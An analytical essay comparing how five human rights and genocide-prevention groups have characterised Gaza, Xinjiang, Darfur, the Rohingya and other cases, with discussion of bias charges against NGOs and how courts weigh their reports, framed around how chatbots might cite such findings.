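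Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, and B'Tselem concluded the same in July 2025. Human Rights Watch found in December 2024 that Israel had committed extermination and "acts of genocide" by depriving people of water, and said this may amount to the crime of genocide. Israel rejects these findings, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

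This is about five times as long as the original. If space is short, "Amnesty International (2024) and B'Tselem (2025) concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza" is accurate. Omitting Human Rights Watch is better than misstating its finding.

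## Genocide Watch, the Lemkin Institute, and how the five groups differ on other conflicts

Genocide Watch and the Lemkin Institute both say that Israel has committed genocide in Gaza. Unlike the three organizations that investigated it, their job is to warn of genocide, ideally before mass killing starts. They therefore act on weaker evidence than an investigator would accept, and mostly on evidence gathered by others.

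### Genocide Watch's stages and alerts

Gregory Stanton founded Genocide Watch in 1999 and built it around his own model of how genocides develop. Stanton (2013), in *Ten Stages of Genocide*, traces the model to a briefing paper he gave at the US State Department in 1996. It had eight stages then, and he later added discrimination and persecution. The list now runs:

1. Classification: people divide society into "us" and "them".
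2. Symbolization: names, clothing or other signs mark the groups out.
3. Discrimination: law or custom denies one group its rights.
4. Dehumanization: propaganda likens the group to animals or disease.
5. Organization: the state or militias recruit, train and arm.
6. Polarization: extremists drive the groups apart and silence moderates.
7. Preparation: leaders plan the killing.
8. Persecution: the perpetrators single out victims, seize their property or confine them.
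9. Extermination: mass killing begins.
10. Denial: the perpetrators hide the evidence and deny the crime.

Stanton (1996), in *The Ten Stages of Genocide*, calls the stages "predictable but not inexorable". The Montreal Holocaust Museum's *The ten stages of genocide* notes that they need not come in order and that several can be present at once. Stanton drew the model from past genocides, which limits its use for forecasting. Many societies classify, discriminate and polarize without reaching mass killing, so no one can use the list alone to estimate how likely a country at stage 6 is to reach stage 9.

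Stanton calls Stage 9 "extermination," by which he means the mass killing that lawyers call genocide. Human Rights Watch accused Israel of extermination in a different sense, as a crime against humanity. A chatbot could easily treat the two as the same accusation.

Genocide Watch issues three levels of alert. A "Genocide Watch" means that the early stages are visible, a "Genocide Warning" means that a society has reached preparation and persecution, and a "Genocide Emergency" means that massacres or other acts of genocide are under way. These definitions describe how far events have gone, but they set no standard of proof and do not require ruling out other explanations, as the International Court of Justice would. Genocide Watch also covers more than the Convention does, including political mass murder, ethnic cleansing and other "genocide-like crimes", according to a description on the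 website of the journalist Linda Melvern.

Some Genocide Watch alerts have a named author. Nat Hill wrote the 2022 warning about Azerbaijan, according to the encyclopedia entry *Genocide Watch*. The organization also publishes material that isn't its own position. Condon and Condon (2024) published *Genocide is Never Justifiable*, about Israel and Hamas, on the Genocide Watch blog under a disclaimer that the views were their own. The main website has also reposted a Pakistani magazine's article on the World Court. A chatbot that finds a claim on either site therefore has to check who made it.

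### What Genocide Watch said about Hamas and Israel

Within weeks of 7 October 2023, Genocide Watch issued an emergency alert stating that "the massacres by Hamas constituted acts of genocide", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel*. In a second statement, on 24 October, Stanton, Israel Charny and other scholars said that Hamas's actions against Israeli civilians qualified as genocide and crimes against humanity.

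By September 2025 it had accused Israel as well. A text dated 17 September, which TRANSCEND Media Service (2025) republished, includes the sentence "Israel is committing genocide against Palestinians". A longer piece from that month, TRANSCEND Media Service's *Israel’s Twelve Tactics of Genocide Denial* (2025), keeps the accusation against Hamas, which it calls "a genocidal terrorist organization".

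In its July 2026 report on Gaza, Genocide Watch (2026) wrote that Israel "continues to commit acts that constitute genocide" and placed Gaza at stages 8, 9 and 10. The report is about two pages long. It opens with the UN commission's finding, lists casualties, displacement and attacks on hospitals, and describes no interviews or site visits by Genocide Watch. It says that Israel has officially expressed an intent to destroy part of Gaza's population, but does not discuss rival explanations. It also again describes Hamas's attacks as genocidal, so an AI answer that cites Genocide Watch against only one side omits half of the group's position.

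### Objections to Genocide Watch

The most damaging criticism concerns the genocide warning that Genocide Watch issued against Armenia during the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Ethnic Armenians, who call this region of Azerbaijan Artsakh, had their own unrecognized government there. The genocide scholar Henry Theriault wrote in *Genocide Studies International* in 2022 that the country report behind the warning depended on Azerbaijani nationalist sources, and that Genocide Watch refused to change the warning substantially when critics pointed out the flaws. He argued that the warning may have discouraged outside intervention by making Azerbaijan's attack look like defence. Another genocide scholar, Armen Marsoobian, also found factual errors in the alerts.

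By September 2023 Genocide Watch was warning of genocide *by* Azerbaijan, writing that "the silent genocide has become overt". It was reasonable to change its view as events changed, but a model trained on the 2020 alert and not the later warning would have named the wrong side. Theriault's complaint also suggests that alerts can be poorly checked.

Stanton's legal views are also unusual. He and three co-authors argued in a 2007 article that "ethnic cleansing" is a euphemism that bleaches the atrocities of genocide, and he rejects the ICJ's reasoning that an aim of expulsion can defeat a claim of genocidal intent. His view is defensible as a position on what the law should be, but it means that Genocide Watch may say "genocide" where the Court would not. Abdalbar (2023), in an entry for the Perpetrator Studies Network, criticizes the model's policy advice. Stanton suggests promoting a shared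 national language and identity, which Abdalbar says ignores the part nation-states have played in modern genocides.

### The Lemkin Institute's alerts and statements

The Lemkin Institute grew out of a project on genocide prevention in Iraq and registered as a nonprofit in Pennsylvania in August 2021, according to Stoll's *Exposed* (2024). It relies on volunteers and donations and does not publicly list its donors, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Lemkin Institute for Genocide Prevention*.

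In *How We Identify Genocide*, the Lemkin Institute says its purpose is to raise red flags just when this may be "inconvenient for states and large human rights organizations". It treats genocide as a process with ten recurring patterns, of which mass killing is only one, and publishes two main kinds of alert. A Red Flag Alert means recent developments could push a society towards mass atrocity. An Active Genocide Alert means the institute sees "clear signs of genocide in process".

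The Lemkin Institute sets a low threshold for its *Red Flag Alerts for Genocide*, which cover massacres of Alawites in Syria but also a proposed American registry of autistic people and an immigration detention centre in Florida. In June 2025 the institute said it saw "evidence of genocidal intent" in British policy on transgender and intersex people. The Genocide Convention does not protect groups defined by gender identity or sex characteristics, so the claim falls outside the legal definition.

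The Lemkin Institute's active alerts are more selective. In May 2026 they covered Sudan, Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza, the West Bank, and the Tigray and Amhara regions of Ethiopia. In September 2023 the institute issued an alert that identified the Amhara as victims, and less than three weeks later it issued another for Tigray that named Amhara forces among the perpetrators. Both alerts could be correct, but a short answer that mentioned only one would mislead.

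The Lemkin Institute published its *Active Genocide Alert* (2023) on Israel and Palestine on 13 October 2023, six days after Hamas's attack and before Israel's ground invasion. The title describes a genocide in progress, but in the opening the institute warned only that the crisis was "dangerously likely to descend into the mass murder pattern of genocide". Near the end, it wrote that Israel is capable of annihilating Gaza and that this is "what we seem to be seeing now". On Hamas, it wrote that the atrocities suggested the attack "also had genocidal dimensions". The institute said that it could not verify many of the reports itself and had cross-checked media accounts.

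The Lemkin Institute made its full accusation on 29 December 2023, almost a year before Amnesty made its own. *Statement on Why We Call the Israeli Attack on Gaza Genocide* (2023) said that Israel's retaliation amounted "not only to war crimes and crimes against humanity, but also to genocide". The 14-page statement combines quotations from Israeli officials, journalists and social media with press and UN reports on the bombing and siege. It also describes "a pervasive genocidal dynamic on both sides". In September 2024, the institute wrote that Hamas's taunting of hostages' families showed "a cruel genocidal logic".

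In its December statement, the institute says it "does not seek to make an airtight legal case for genocide", and the statement does not make one. One passage suggests that Israel may be weakening Gaza's population in order to bring about "its annihilation or expulsion". Before the ICJ, an aim of expulsion could defeat the claim, as it defeated Croatia's. The institute doesn't see this as a problem because it follows Raphael Lemkin's idea that replacing one people with another is itself a phase of genocide. The statement is also loosely edited, finding acts (a) and (b) of the Convention's list in one place and then referring back to them as (b) and (c).

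In April 2024 the Lemkin Institute extended its accusation to the West Bank, writing that Israel was committing genocide "across Palestine". B'Tselem found genocide only in Gaza. A text republished by TRANSCEND Media Service, apparently from Genocide Watch, accuses Israel of genocide in Gaza and crimes against humanity in the West Bank.

### The dispute over Lemkin's name

Raphael Lemkin's relatives want the Lemkin Institute to stop using his name. Their spokesman, Joseph Lemkin, is an American lawyer and Raphael's first cousin once removed, according to the Jewish Exponent's *Philadelphia Institute’s Use of the Term ‘Genocide’ Leads to Legal Dispute*. In September 2025, he and the European Jewish Association asked Pennsylvania's governor and charity regulators to act. Their lawyers called the institute's positions "anathema to Mr. Lemkin's belief system", eJewishPhilanthropy's *What's in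 a Name?* reports. By June 2026, the campaigners had also written to the Justice Department and the tax authorities, according to a press release from the association on Fortune's website (2026).

Relatives told Israel National News that the October 2023 alert was the breaking point, because it warned about Israel under the Lemkin name just after the massacre. In that remark, they did not mention that the alert also condemned Hamas's attack.

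According to Jewish News' *Family of Jewish Lawyer who coined term ‘genocide’ combat institute*, the institute replied that it had told Joseph Lemkin's lawyers it was open to discussing the name and never heard back. It also said the complainants seemed more interested in a political campaign. The complainants say in an EZ Newswire release that the institute refused to change the name and used the dispute to raise money. A man named Peter Raphael Lemkin has since joined the institute's board. The Washington Examiner's *They stole a Holocaust survivor’s name* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the institute, reports that the family has had no contact with him.

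None of this shows whether the Lemkin Institute is right about Gaza. But readers could easily assume from its name that it is the guardian of Lemkin's legacy, so an answer that cites it should describe it as an advocacy group founded in 2021.

### How an alert differs from an investigation

Both an alert and an investigation can call a conflict genocide, but someone issuing an alert worries most about staying silent while people die and accepts some false alarms, while an investigator preparing a legal finding worries more about making an accusation the evidence doesn't support. The Lemkin Institute published its conclusion after 12 weeks of war, and Amnesty didn't reach the same one until December 2024.

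The Trebuchet's *The Lemkin Institute Issues Urgent Appeals on Genocide in Gaza* summarizes the institute's complaint that the major NGOs acknowledged genocide too late. If Amnesty's finding of genocide is right, the complaint has some merit. But the NGOs' later agreement does not show that the early evidence was sufficient.

Early warning also doesn't require the word "genocide". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project forecasts mass killing instead, because the legal definition of genocide depends on what perpetrators intend. The Lemkin Institute, by contrast, has said that people may differ about the definition but "may not use definitional disputes to deny genocide", according to Common Dreams' *Genocide Prevention Group Says 'Israel Must Be Stopped Now'*. That leaves little room for accepting the facts but doubting the intent, as many of the lawyers who object do.

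### Seven cases compared

In the table, "no mandate" means the case falls outside B'Tselem's work, which covers territory under Israeli control. "No finding" means the group has made no known genocide determination, although it may have documented grave abuses.

| Case | Amnesty International | Human Rights Watch | B'Tselem | Genocide Watch | Lemkin Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's conduct in Gaza | Genocide (2024) | Extermination and "acts of genocide" (2024) | Genocide (2025) | Genocide (2025, 2026) | Genocide (2023) |
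| Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 | Crimes against humanity (2025) | Crimes against humanity (2024) | No finding | "Acts of genocide" (2023) | "Genocidal dimensions" (2023) |
| Xinjiang | Crimes against humanity (2021) | Crimes against humanity (2021) | No mandate | Joined an appeal alleging acts of genocide (2020) | No active alert |
| The Rohingya | Crimes against humanity (2018) | Crimes against humanity and "acts of genocide" (2022) | No mandate | Genocide | No active alert |
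| Darfur | War crimes, possible crimes against humanity (2025) | Crimes against humanity, ethnic cleansing, possible genocide (2024) | No mandate | Genocide | Active Genocide Alert (2023, updated 2025) |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | No finding | No finding | No mandate | Genocide, up to stage 9 (2023) | Active Genocide Alert (2023) |
| Nigeria | Crimes against humanity by Boko Haram; no genocide finding | Crimes against humanity by Boko Haram; no genocide finding | No mandate | Site carries claims of genocide against Christians | No active alert |

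Some entries have stronger evidence than others. Genocide Watch's entries for Darfur and the Rohingya rely on Wikipedia's *Ten stages of genocide*, which lists the past genocides behind Stanton's model. This is weaker evidence than a dated alert. A claim on Genocide Watch's site about Nigeria, where jihadists and other armed groups have killed both Christians and Muslims, may come from an article by someone outside the group. The Lemkin Institute did not exist in 2017, when Myanmar's army drove out the Rohingya, so the lack of an active alert is weak evidence of its opinion.

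In Darfur, in western Sudan, a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces has attacked the Masalit and other non-Arab communities since 2023. In a 2024 report on the city of El Geneina, Human Rights Watch found ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and raised the possibility that the attackers intended to destroy the Masalit. The Lemkin Institute wrote in August 2025 that the violence fits "squarely within the legal and historic framework of genocide". The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute's first Sudan alert relied on accounts from the UN human rights office and major NGOs. A chatbot that counts every group as a separate source may therefore count the same research twice.

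### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is the best test of whether the use of "genocide" depends on how severe the abuse is. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared that China was committing genocide and crimes against humanity against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and other minorities there. The Biden administration kept the determination. China denies the accusation and describes its detention camps as vocational centres set up to counter extremism.

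Human Rights Watch published its legal analysis that April, working with a clinic at Stanford Law School. It found crimes against humanity, including mass detention, torture, forced labour and violations of reproductive rights. The group said it had not documented the intent that genocide requires, but that such evidence might still emerge. Amnesty's June report drew on interviews with more than 50 former detainees and found the crimes against humanity of imprisonment, torture and persecution. Its lead researcher, Jonathan Loeb, said the work had not established every element of genocide, but that it had covered only a small part of what there was to investigate.

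The argument that genocide occurred in Xinjiang is based mainly on the prevention of births. The region's official birth rate roughly halved between 2017 and 2019, while the authorities enforced birth limits with sterilization, contraceptive devices and detention. Preventing births within a group is act (d) in the Genocide Convention's definition. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, found genocide on that basis alone.

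The difficulty is again intent. China's aim would be genocidal if it meant to shrink the Uyghur population until it could no longer survive as a group, but not if it meant to control and assimilate the population by force. The Myanmar judgment could revive the argument, because the ICJ counted the prevention of births against Myanmar. But the judges considered it together with mass killing, and no one has documented killing on that scale in Xinjiang. The Court is unlikely to rule on this because China does not accept its jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention.

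Human Rights Watch's caution about Gaza looks less unusual beside its position on Xinjiang. In both cases it described terrible conduct by a powerful state but declined to say that intent had been proved. Amnesty reached different conclusions in the two cases, finding genocide in Gaza and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. The evidence might justify the difference, since Gaza has far more documented deaths and many more public statements by officials. Both groups found crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, so a chatbot that wrote only "Amnesty and Human Rights Watch did not find genocide" would give the false impression that they denied anything grave had happened there.

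### Deferring to "human rights groups"

The phrase "human rights groups say" can refer to any column of the table. People who work on atrocities merge the columns too. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Atrocity Alert No. 423* (2025) put Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières under one headline about organizations that "determine" Israel's conduct to be genocidal. Human Rights Watch had said only that the acts "may amount to" genocide. These documents can't show whether models make the same mistake or give more weight to Amnesty than to the Lemkin Institute, but they do show how much information a model would lose by treating the groups as interchangeable.

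Suppose a developer told a model to call an event genocide whenever a human rights group has done so. If any of the five groups counts, the model would use the term for Gaza, Darfur and Nagorno-Karabakh, and probably for Hamas's attack, Xinjiang and the Rohingya. The developer would also have to decide whether to include British policy on transgender people. If only Amnesty counts, the model would use the term for Gaza but not for the other six cases. If Amnesty and Human Rights Watch must both have made a full finding, the model would not use it for any of the seven, including the Rohingya, where the ICJ has now ruled that Myanmar committed genocide.

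Deferring to the US government instead would not make the answers more consistent. It has called the treatment of the Uyghurs and the Rohingya genocide, and in January 2025 it said the same of the Rapid Support Forces' actions in Sudan, but it rejects the accusation against Israel. A developer who used NGOs as the source on Gaza and the US government on Xinjiang would get "genocide" both times, and one who did the reverse would get it neither time. A developer who wants one standard for every conflict has to choose it first, and then make sure the model's answers include who reached each conclusion and which crime they found.

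## Charges of advocacy bias and the research on NGO reporting

Critics who call Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch biased may mean that the group studies some countries far more than others, that it gets facts wrong or trusts poor witnesses, that it chooses harsher legal labels than its evidence supports, or that its staff and donors have taken a side. These charges need different evidence, and one can be true of a group even if the others are not. Heavy coverage of Israel, for instance, doesn't make any single report on Israel false.

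Political scientists have tested some of these charges with data. Their research on how NGOs report helps in judging how much weight a genocide finding deserves. It is little help in finding out how much weight a chatbot gives such a finding, because they did not study how language models use the reports.

### Who makes the charges

NGO Monitor, an organization in Jerusalem whose legal name is the Institute for NGO Research, has made all four charges for years. It tracks human rights and aid groups and is openly hostile to many of them. Speaking for the organization in *Written Testimony* to a US House subcommittee, Schiffmiller (2023) called human rights NGOs "among the leading purveyors" of a new antisemitism. When Human Rights Watch published its report on water in Gaza, NGO Monitor's founder, Gerald Steinberg, dismissed it as "innuendo, speculation and international legal fiction", according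 to The Jerusalem Post. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Human Rights Watch’s top Israel-Palestine staffer quits over shelved report criticizing Israel* (2026) describes NGO Monitor as a "pro-Israel advocacy group". Advocacy doesn't make NGO Monitor's criticisms or Amnesty's findings wrong, but both need checking.

Another critic, Danielle Haas, worked inside Human Rights Watch as a senior editor from 2009 to 2023 and left shortly after the Hamas attack. In 2019, Haas told the organization's general counsel that criticism of Israeli policy, much of which Haas shared, was not the problem. Haas now runs EiGHT, an Israeli organization that monitors humanitarian NGOs.

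### Which countries the groups study

Haas edited the World Report, Human Rights Watch's annual review of about 100 countries, for 13 years. *The Human-Rights Establishment* (Haas, 2024) reports that the chapter on Israel and Palestine was longer than over 90 percent of the others, including those on some very repressive states. Haas repeatedly asked colleagues why and never got a clear answer.

Length is a crude measure, partly because the chapter covers the Palestinian Authority and Hamas as well as Israel. Haas had suggested to colleagues one innocent explanation for its length, that researchers had better access there than in North Korea or Iran. But Haas mainly wanted Human Rights Watch to tell readers the reason, whatever it was, and that seems a fair request.

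Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, analysed Amnesty's reports and press releases on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000 to find out why it wrote more about some countries than others. Abuses helped explain how much Amnesty wrote about a country, but so did its past reporting on that country, the state's power, American military aid and media attention. Israel receives a great deal of American military aid, is constantly in the news, and has been a subject of Amnesty reports for decades. Those factors would probably produce heavy coverage even if nobody at Amnesty was biased against Israel. They also make the volume of coverage a poor guide to where abuses are worst.

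Human rights groups' reporting also depends on their access to information. *Silencing Their Critics*, which combines cross-national data with evidence from Egypt, found that international criticism increases when a government imposes a few restrictions on local civil society but decreases when it combines many kinds. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, an Emory University dissertation, used text analysis on nearly 40,000 reports from more than 90 human rights organizations. It found that groups that did not engage governments directly tended to over-report on states with generally good records and under-report on states with bad ones, because they knew more about places with strong civil societies. Groups that did engage governments directly focused on the worst states but were less likely to criticize them harshly.

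Amnesty International answers the charge with a written policy on impartiality. Its *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023) explains that researchers should look at abuses on both sides of a war but should not give them equal space if one side has committed far more violations. This rule is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Amnesty has applied it fairly, because the count of violations depends partly on what Amnesty chooses to investigate.

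Critics can cite the timing of Amnesty International's reports on Gaza. Its *Targeting Civilians*, which found that Hamas and other Palestinian groups had committed crimes against humanity, came out in December 2025, more than two years after the October 7 attack and a year after its genocide finding against Israel. Hamas called the report "lies" and Israel accused Amnesty of bias, according to AFP's *Amnesty accuses Hamas of crimes against humanity on Oct 7 and afterwards* (2025). Human Rights Watch published in the opposite order, accusing Palestinian armed groups of crimes against humanity five months before it released its report on water. Its report on the armed groups led some Palestinian groups to call for a possible boycott of Human Rights Watch.

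B'Tselem is selective by design because its mandate is limited. A group's choice of countries matters fairly little for an answer about one conflict, but much more when a user asks which governments commit the worst abuses, or when a model answers from recall and was trained on more text about some conflicts than others.

### Facts and witnesses

NGO Monitor's most detailed case against evidence from Gaza is Steinberg and Vincent Chebat's *Analysis of the Human Rights Watch/Oxfam Allegations*. It examines a submission that Human Rights Watch and the charity Oxfam made to the US government in March 2024 about Israel's use of American military aid. It does not cover the report on water. Steinberg and Vincent Chebat found that 18 of the submission's 37 footnotes cited the two groups' own earlier publications. Many of the others cited the Hamas-controlled health ministry, UN agencies, the press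 or unnamed witnesses. They also complained that the submission left out Israeli and American material that conflicted with its claims.

Self-citation can mislead a reader or chatbot into counting every footnote as a separate confirmation, but it isn't a fault in itself, because a summary of earlier fieldwork has to cite that fieldwork. Three of the eight footnotes in NGO Monitor's own analysis cite Steinberg or NGO Monitor.

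One disputed case is an Israeli strike on an ambulance outside al-Shifa hospital on 3 November 2023. The health ministry reported 15 deaths and 60 injuries, and Israel said the ambulance was carrying fighters. Human Rights Watch interviewed a witness, a photographer and a hospital director, verified videos and photographs, and found no evidence of military use. NGO Monitor responds that the Biden administration confirmed that Hamas had used the ambulance, but the words it quotes, that Hamas "tried to sneak its fighters out of the Gaza Strip", don't show that fighters were in that ambulance. Human Rights Watch could still easily have missed them, since it interviewed only a handful of people.

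Human Rights Watch added that the number of casualties suggested a disproportionate attack even if the ambulance had carried fighters. NGO Monitor's objection is partly right, because proportionality depends on what commanders expected when they ordered the strike, and outsiders rarely know that. But casualty figures are still evidence of what a commander should have expected, so NGO Monitor goes too far in treating the question as one only the army can answer.

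Outside experts have been able to examine the evidence behind one Amnesty publication much more closely. In a press release on 4 August 2022, Amnesty accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by operating from schools, hospitals and residential areas. A Ukrainian government centre alleged that the witnesses had spoken under pressure in Russian-controlled prisons and "filtration camps" (Kizilov, 2022, *People testified under pressure in the scandalous Amnesty International report*). Amnesty denied this and said its own researchers had interviewed every witness in Ukrainian-controlled territory.

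Amnesty later asked five specialists in the laws of war to review the press release. They saw successive drafts, internal emails and the confidential evidence, and interviewed nearly all the staff involved (Gillard, Heller and colleagues, 2023, *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release*). Amnesty's researchers had documented at least 42 cases of soldiers operating near civilians in 19 towns and villages, including 22 involving schools and six involving hospitals. The panel judged the main factual finding "reasonably substantiated". Because it could not verify the facts on the ground, it meant that the evidence could reasonably support the finding.

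The one clear factual error was in the press release, which implied that satellite images had confirmed the presence of troops near civilians. The images had confirmed only destruction around sites where researchers themselves had seen troops, and Amnesty's imagery specialists had asked for the sentence to be removed. The legal panel also questioned the word "pattern", which is relevant to Gaza because Amnesty used 15 air strikes there as evidence of a pattern.

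Researchers have also compared Amnesty's reports with the annual human rights reports of the US State Department, which has very different loyalties. Poe, Carey and Vazquez (2001), in *How Are These Pictures Different?*, scored both sets of reports on a five-point scale of state violence for 1976 to 1995. The scores mostly agreed. Where they differed, the State Department was sometimes easier on American allies, and the gap narrowed over the years. This counts against the idea that Amnesty's reporting is wildly distorted, but the scale is too coarse to check the facts of a particular air strike. American diplomats also draw on NGO reports, so the two sources are not fully independent.

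Errors seem more likely when news coverage is heavy and information is poor. In *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013) argue that Amnesty has good reason to vet its allegations carefully, since its influence depends on its credibility, but that news coverage pushes it to comment even when its information is poor. In *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations?*, Rodgers (2009) found that both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had adapted their structures and advocacy to suit the global media. Gaza has had enormous news coverage, and Amnesty had no staff there. If Hill, Moore and Mukherjee are right, statements from the first weeks of the war deserve more caution than reports that took a year to prepare.

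*Dueling incentives*, a study of advocacy about sexual violence during Liberia's civil war, found that two frequently cited "facts" about rape there were inaccurate. Repetition can make such errors look like facts, which is a particular danger for a model that answers from recall.

### The legal label

The panel on Ukraine criticized Amnesty's legal analysis much more than its factual findings. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an army must protect civilians near its positions "to the maximum extent feasible". To show a violation, Amnesty therefore had to show that the soldiers had a feasible alternative. Its researchers believed that other sites nearby would have served just as well militarily, but their only evidence for this was their own opinion. They had no information from the Ukrainian army about why it chose its positions.

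The panel concluded that Amnesty could have said Ukrainian forces "could or might" have broken the law, but that saying they did was too categorical. It also found that Amnesty had not made clear that it was relying on its own progressive interpretation of the law, under which defenders must warn nearby civilians. Some Amnesty staff had raised much the same concerns before publication. The panel was convinced that everyone had acted in good faith, so this looks more like a failure of review than an attempt to mislead.

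Amnesty did not handle the criticism well at first. Its Ukrainian office had objected that the report was one-sided and that the defence ministry had too little time to reply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Amnesty Ukraine international office ignored us when publishing report* (2022). The office's director resigned. Gigova's *Amnesty regrets 'distress' caused by report on Ukrainian military*, published by CNN, reports that Amnesty apologized for the distress but stood "fully" by its findings. The expert panel finished its review in February 2023, but Amnesty's board did not publish it promptly, which Lieber Institute's *The Expert Panel's Review of Amnesty International's Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* calls "highly disappointing" for an organization that criticizes governments for secrecy. The board eventually accepted the main criticisms in public and recommended changes to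 Amnesty's review process.

People often cite only part of this episode. In Sapir, Haas mentions that Amnesty had not sufficiently substantiated its claim that Ukraine broke the law, but omits the panel's support for Amnesty's factual findings. A defender of Amnesty who mentioned only that support would be just as misleading.

The panel's reasoning partly applies to Amnesty's Gaza report. Amnesty again made a categorical legal finding without knowing what the army's planners knew. But it wrote to the Israeli authorities for almost a year, whereas the panel thought it should have tried harder to get answers from Ukraine. One of the panel's main complaints, that the Ukraine text was a press release, doesn't apply to the Gaza report, which argues its legal case over hundreds of pages.

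Human Rights Watch had a public dispute over a legal label in February 2026. Omar Shakir and Milena Ansari, its entire Israel and Palestine team, resigned after the new executive director, Philippe Bolopion, stopped a report due out on 4 December 2025. The report called Israel's refusal to let Palestinian refugees return a crime against humanity. Kane (2026), in *Researchers at Human Rights Watch Resign Over Blocked Report*, writes that eight departments had reviewed it and that more than 200 employees signed a letter of protest. Human Rights Watch said parts of the research and "the factual basis for our legal conclusions" needed strengthening.

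Each side accuses the other of putting politics before law. Common Dreams reports that Kenneth Roth defended the decision, calling the legal theory "novel and unsupported". Roth had been briefed on the argument but had not read the report. Shakir answered that Human Rights Watch had reached the same legal conclusion in 2023 about the people expelled from the Chagos Islands. Internal emails suggest that both political and legal concerns played a part. One senior official worried that critics would read the report as a call to end Israel's Jewish majority, and another worried that it would damage the group's credibility as a neutral monitor. Drop Site News' *How Human Rights Watch Killed a Report* quotes the head of the refugee division, whose own department had approved the text, as raising "substantive legal and strategic issues".

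The dispute is hard to reconcile with the claim that Human Rights Watch always chooses the harshest label against Israel. It does show that managers sometimes consider reputation when deciding whether to use a label. There is no evidence that they did so when they chose "acts of genocide" over "genocide" in 2024, and the report's caution about intent adequately explains that choice.

Steinberg (2026), an old opponent of Human Rights Watch, gives some credit to its change of leadership. He writes in *Will Human Rights Watch Regain Lost Respect?* that the group now criticizes Israel less and repeats the genocide accusation less often, though he still attacks one of its officials in Brussels. But Human Rights Watch has not dropped the accusation. NGO Monitor's *Human Rights Watch (HRW)* quotes a February 2026 statement in which the group accused Israel of "acts of genocide" during 2025, the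 same narrow phrase it had used before.

### Staff and money

In the best-documented funding failure, Human Rights Watch accepted $470,000 from a Saudi property tycoon in 2012 and promised not to use it for LGBT advocacy in the Middle East and North Africa. It had already identified labour abuses at the donor's company. When the arrangement became public in 2020, Human Rights Watch returned the money, began an independent investigation, and adopted a policy against donations that exclude particular groups or rights. Accepting the gift was a serious lapse, but it gave nobody a reason to exaggerate accusations against Israel.

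Other funding charges are weaker. NGO Monitor cites a leaked document as evidence that Qatar gave Human Rights Watch €3 million in 2018, which Human Rights Watch denies. NGO Monitor also lists $3.1 million from the Open Society Foundations between 2022 and 2024, but that is about 1 percent of Human Rights Watch's income in those years, too little to make it dependent on that donor. Human Rights Watch says it takes no government money, and NGO Monitor objects that outsiders can't verify this. Amnesty describes itself as independent of governments, but NGO Monitor's *Amnesty International (AI)* notes that Amnesty has received money from Britain's aid ministry, the European Union and the Netherlands. All of these donors have been friendly to Israel for most of Amnesty's history, so they are unlikely to sponsor an anti-Israel campaign.

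The charges about staff are more substantial. Haas describes colleagues who were afraid to question the organization's work on Israel and says that, as far as Haas knew, no Jewish employee based in Israel worked on Israel and Palestine. On the day of the Hamas attack, a senior Human Rights Watch official posted that there was "no honor in unlawful attacks on civilians", no matter how just the resistance to apartheid. According to Haas, leaders of Amnesty's American section accepted that a board member's posts about Israel could be seen as antisemitic but took no disciplinary action.

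In July 2026 EiGHT published a 63-page report based on interviews with more than 70 current and former NGO employees. According to Jewish Insider's *Human rights orgs have routinely ignored complaints of antisemitism for years* (2026), the report deals mainly with how employers treated Jewish and Israeli staff and less with the quality of research. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty did not respond to the outlet's questions. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and Haas attributes this to fear of retaliation. Fear is also a common reason for NGOs to withhold witnesses' names in war zones, so a reader who discounts anonymous testimony in one case should do so in the other. The report is not fully independent support for Haas's essay, because Haas runs EiGHT. A separate 2025 survey by OLAM, a network of Jewish workers in the field, found that 55 percent of Jewish employees at human rights NGOs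 had experienced or witnessed antisemitic incidents at work.

A hostile climate could affect research, because people ask fewer questions when they expect trouble for asking them. That is a reason to examine a report's evidence more closely, but it can't show that a particular finding is false. Haas wants independent audits of how NGOs edit, correct and check their work, and the case for them is good. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary also criticizes the two dominant human rights organizations for having self-perpetuating boards. If this refers to Amnesty as well as Human Rights Watch, it is wrong about Amnesty, whose national sections send representatives to an assembly that elects the board. But electing a board doesn't ensure that research is checked carefully, and the Ukraine review found problems that Amnesty's normal process had missed.

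### How international courts weigh NGO reports

International judges, like chatbots, receive reports from organizations they cannot fully check. The International Court of Justice considers NGO reports but does not take them on trust. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, it said the weight of an outside body's report depends on whether the source is partisan or neutral, how it produced the report, and the quality of the material, including whether anyone has admitted something against their own interest. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the judges preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge. They were wary of material from a single source and of anything a party had prepared specially for the case.

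The judges in the Myanmar case took the same approach to the UN mission's reports. Criminal judges can be stricter. In 2013 the International Criminal Court postponed its decision on charges against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and criticized the prosecutor for relying heavily on NGO reports and press articles. Its judges thought such material could give useful background but could not replace a proper investigation.

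By these tests, satellite images and soldiers' own videos of demolitions are the best evidence in the Gaza reports because they depend least on the NGO's word. The videos also come close to an admission against interest. Survivors' testimony is first-hand and dates from the time of the events, but researchers collected most of it remotely. The weakest evidence concerns what was inside a building when a bomb hit it.

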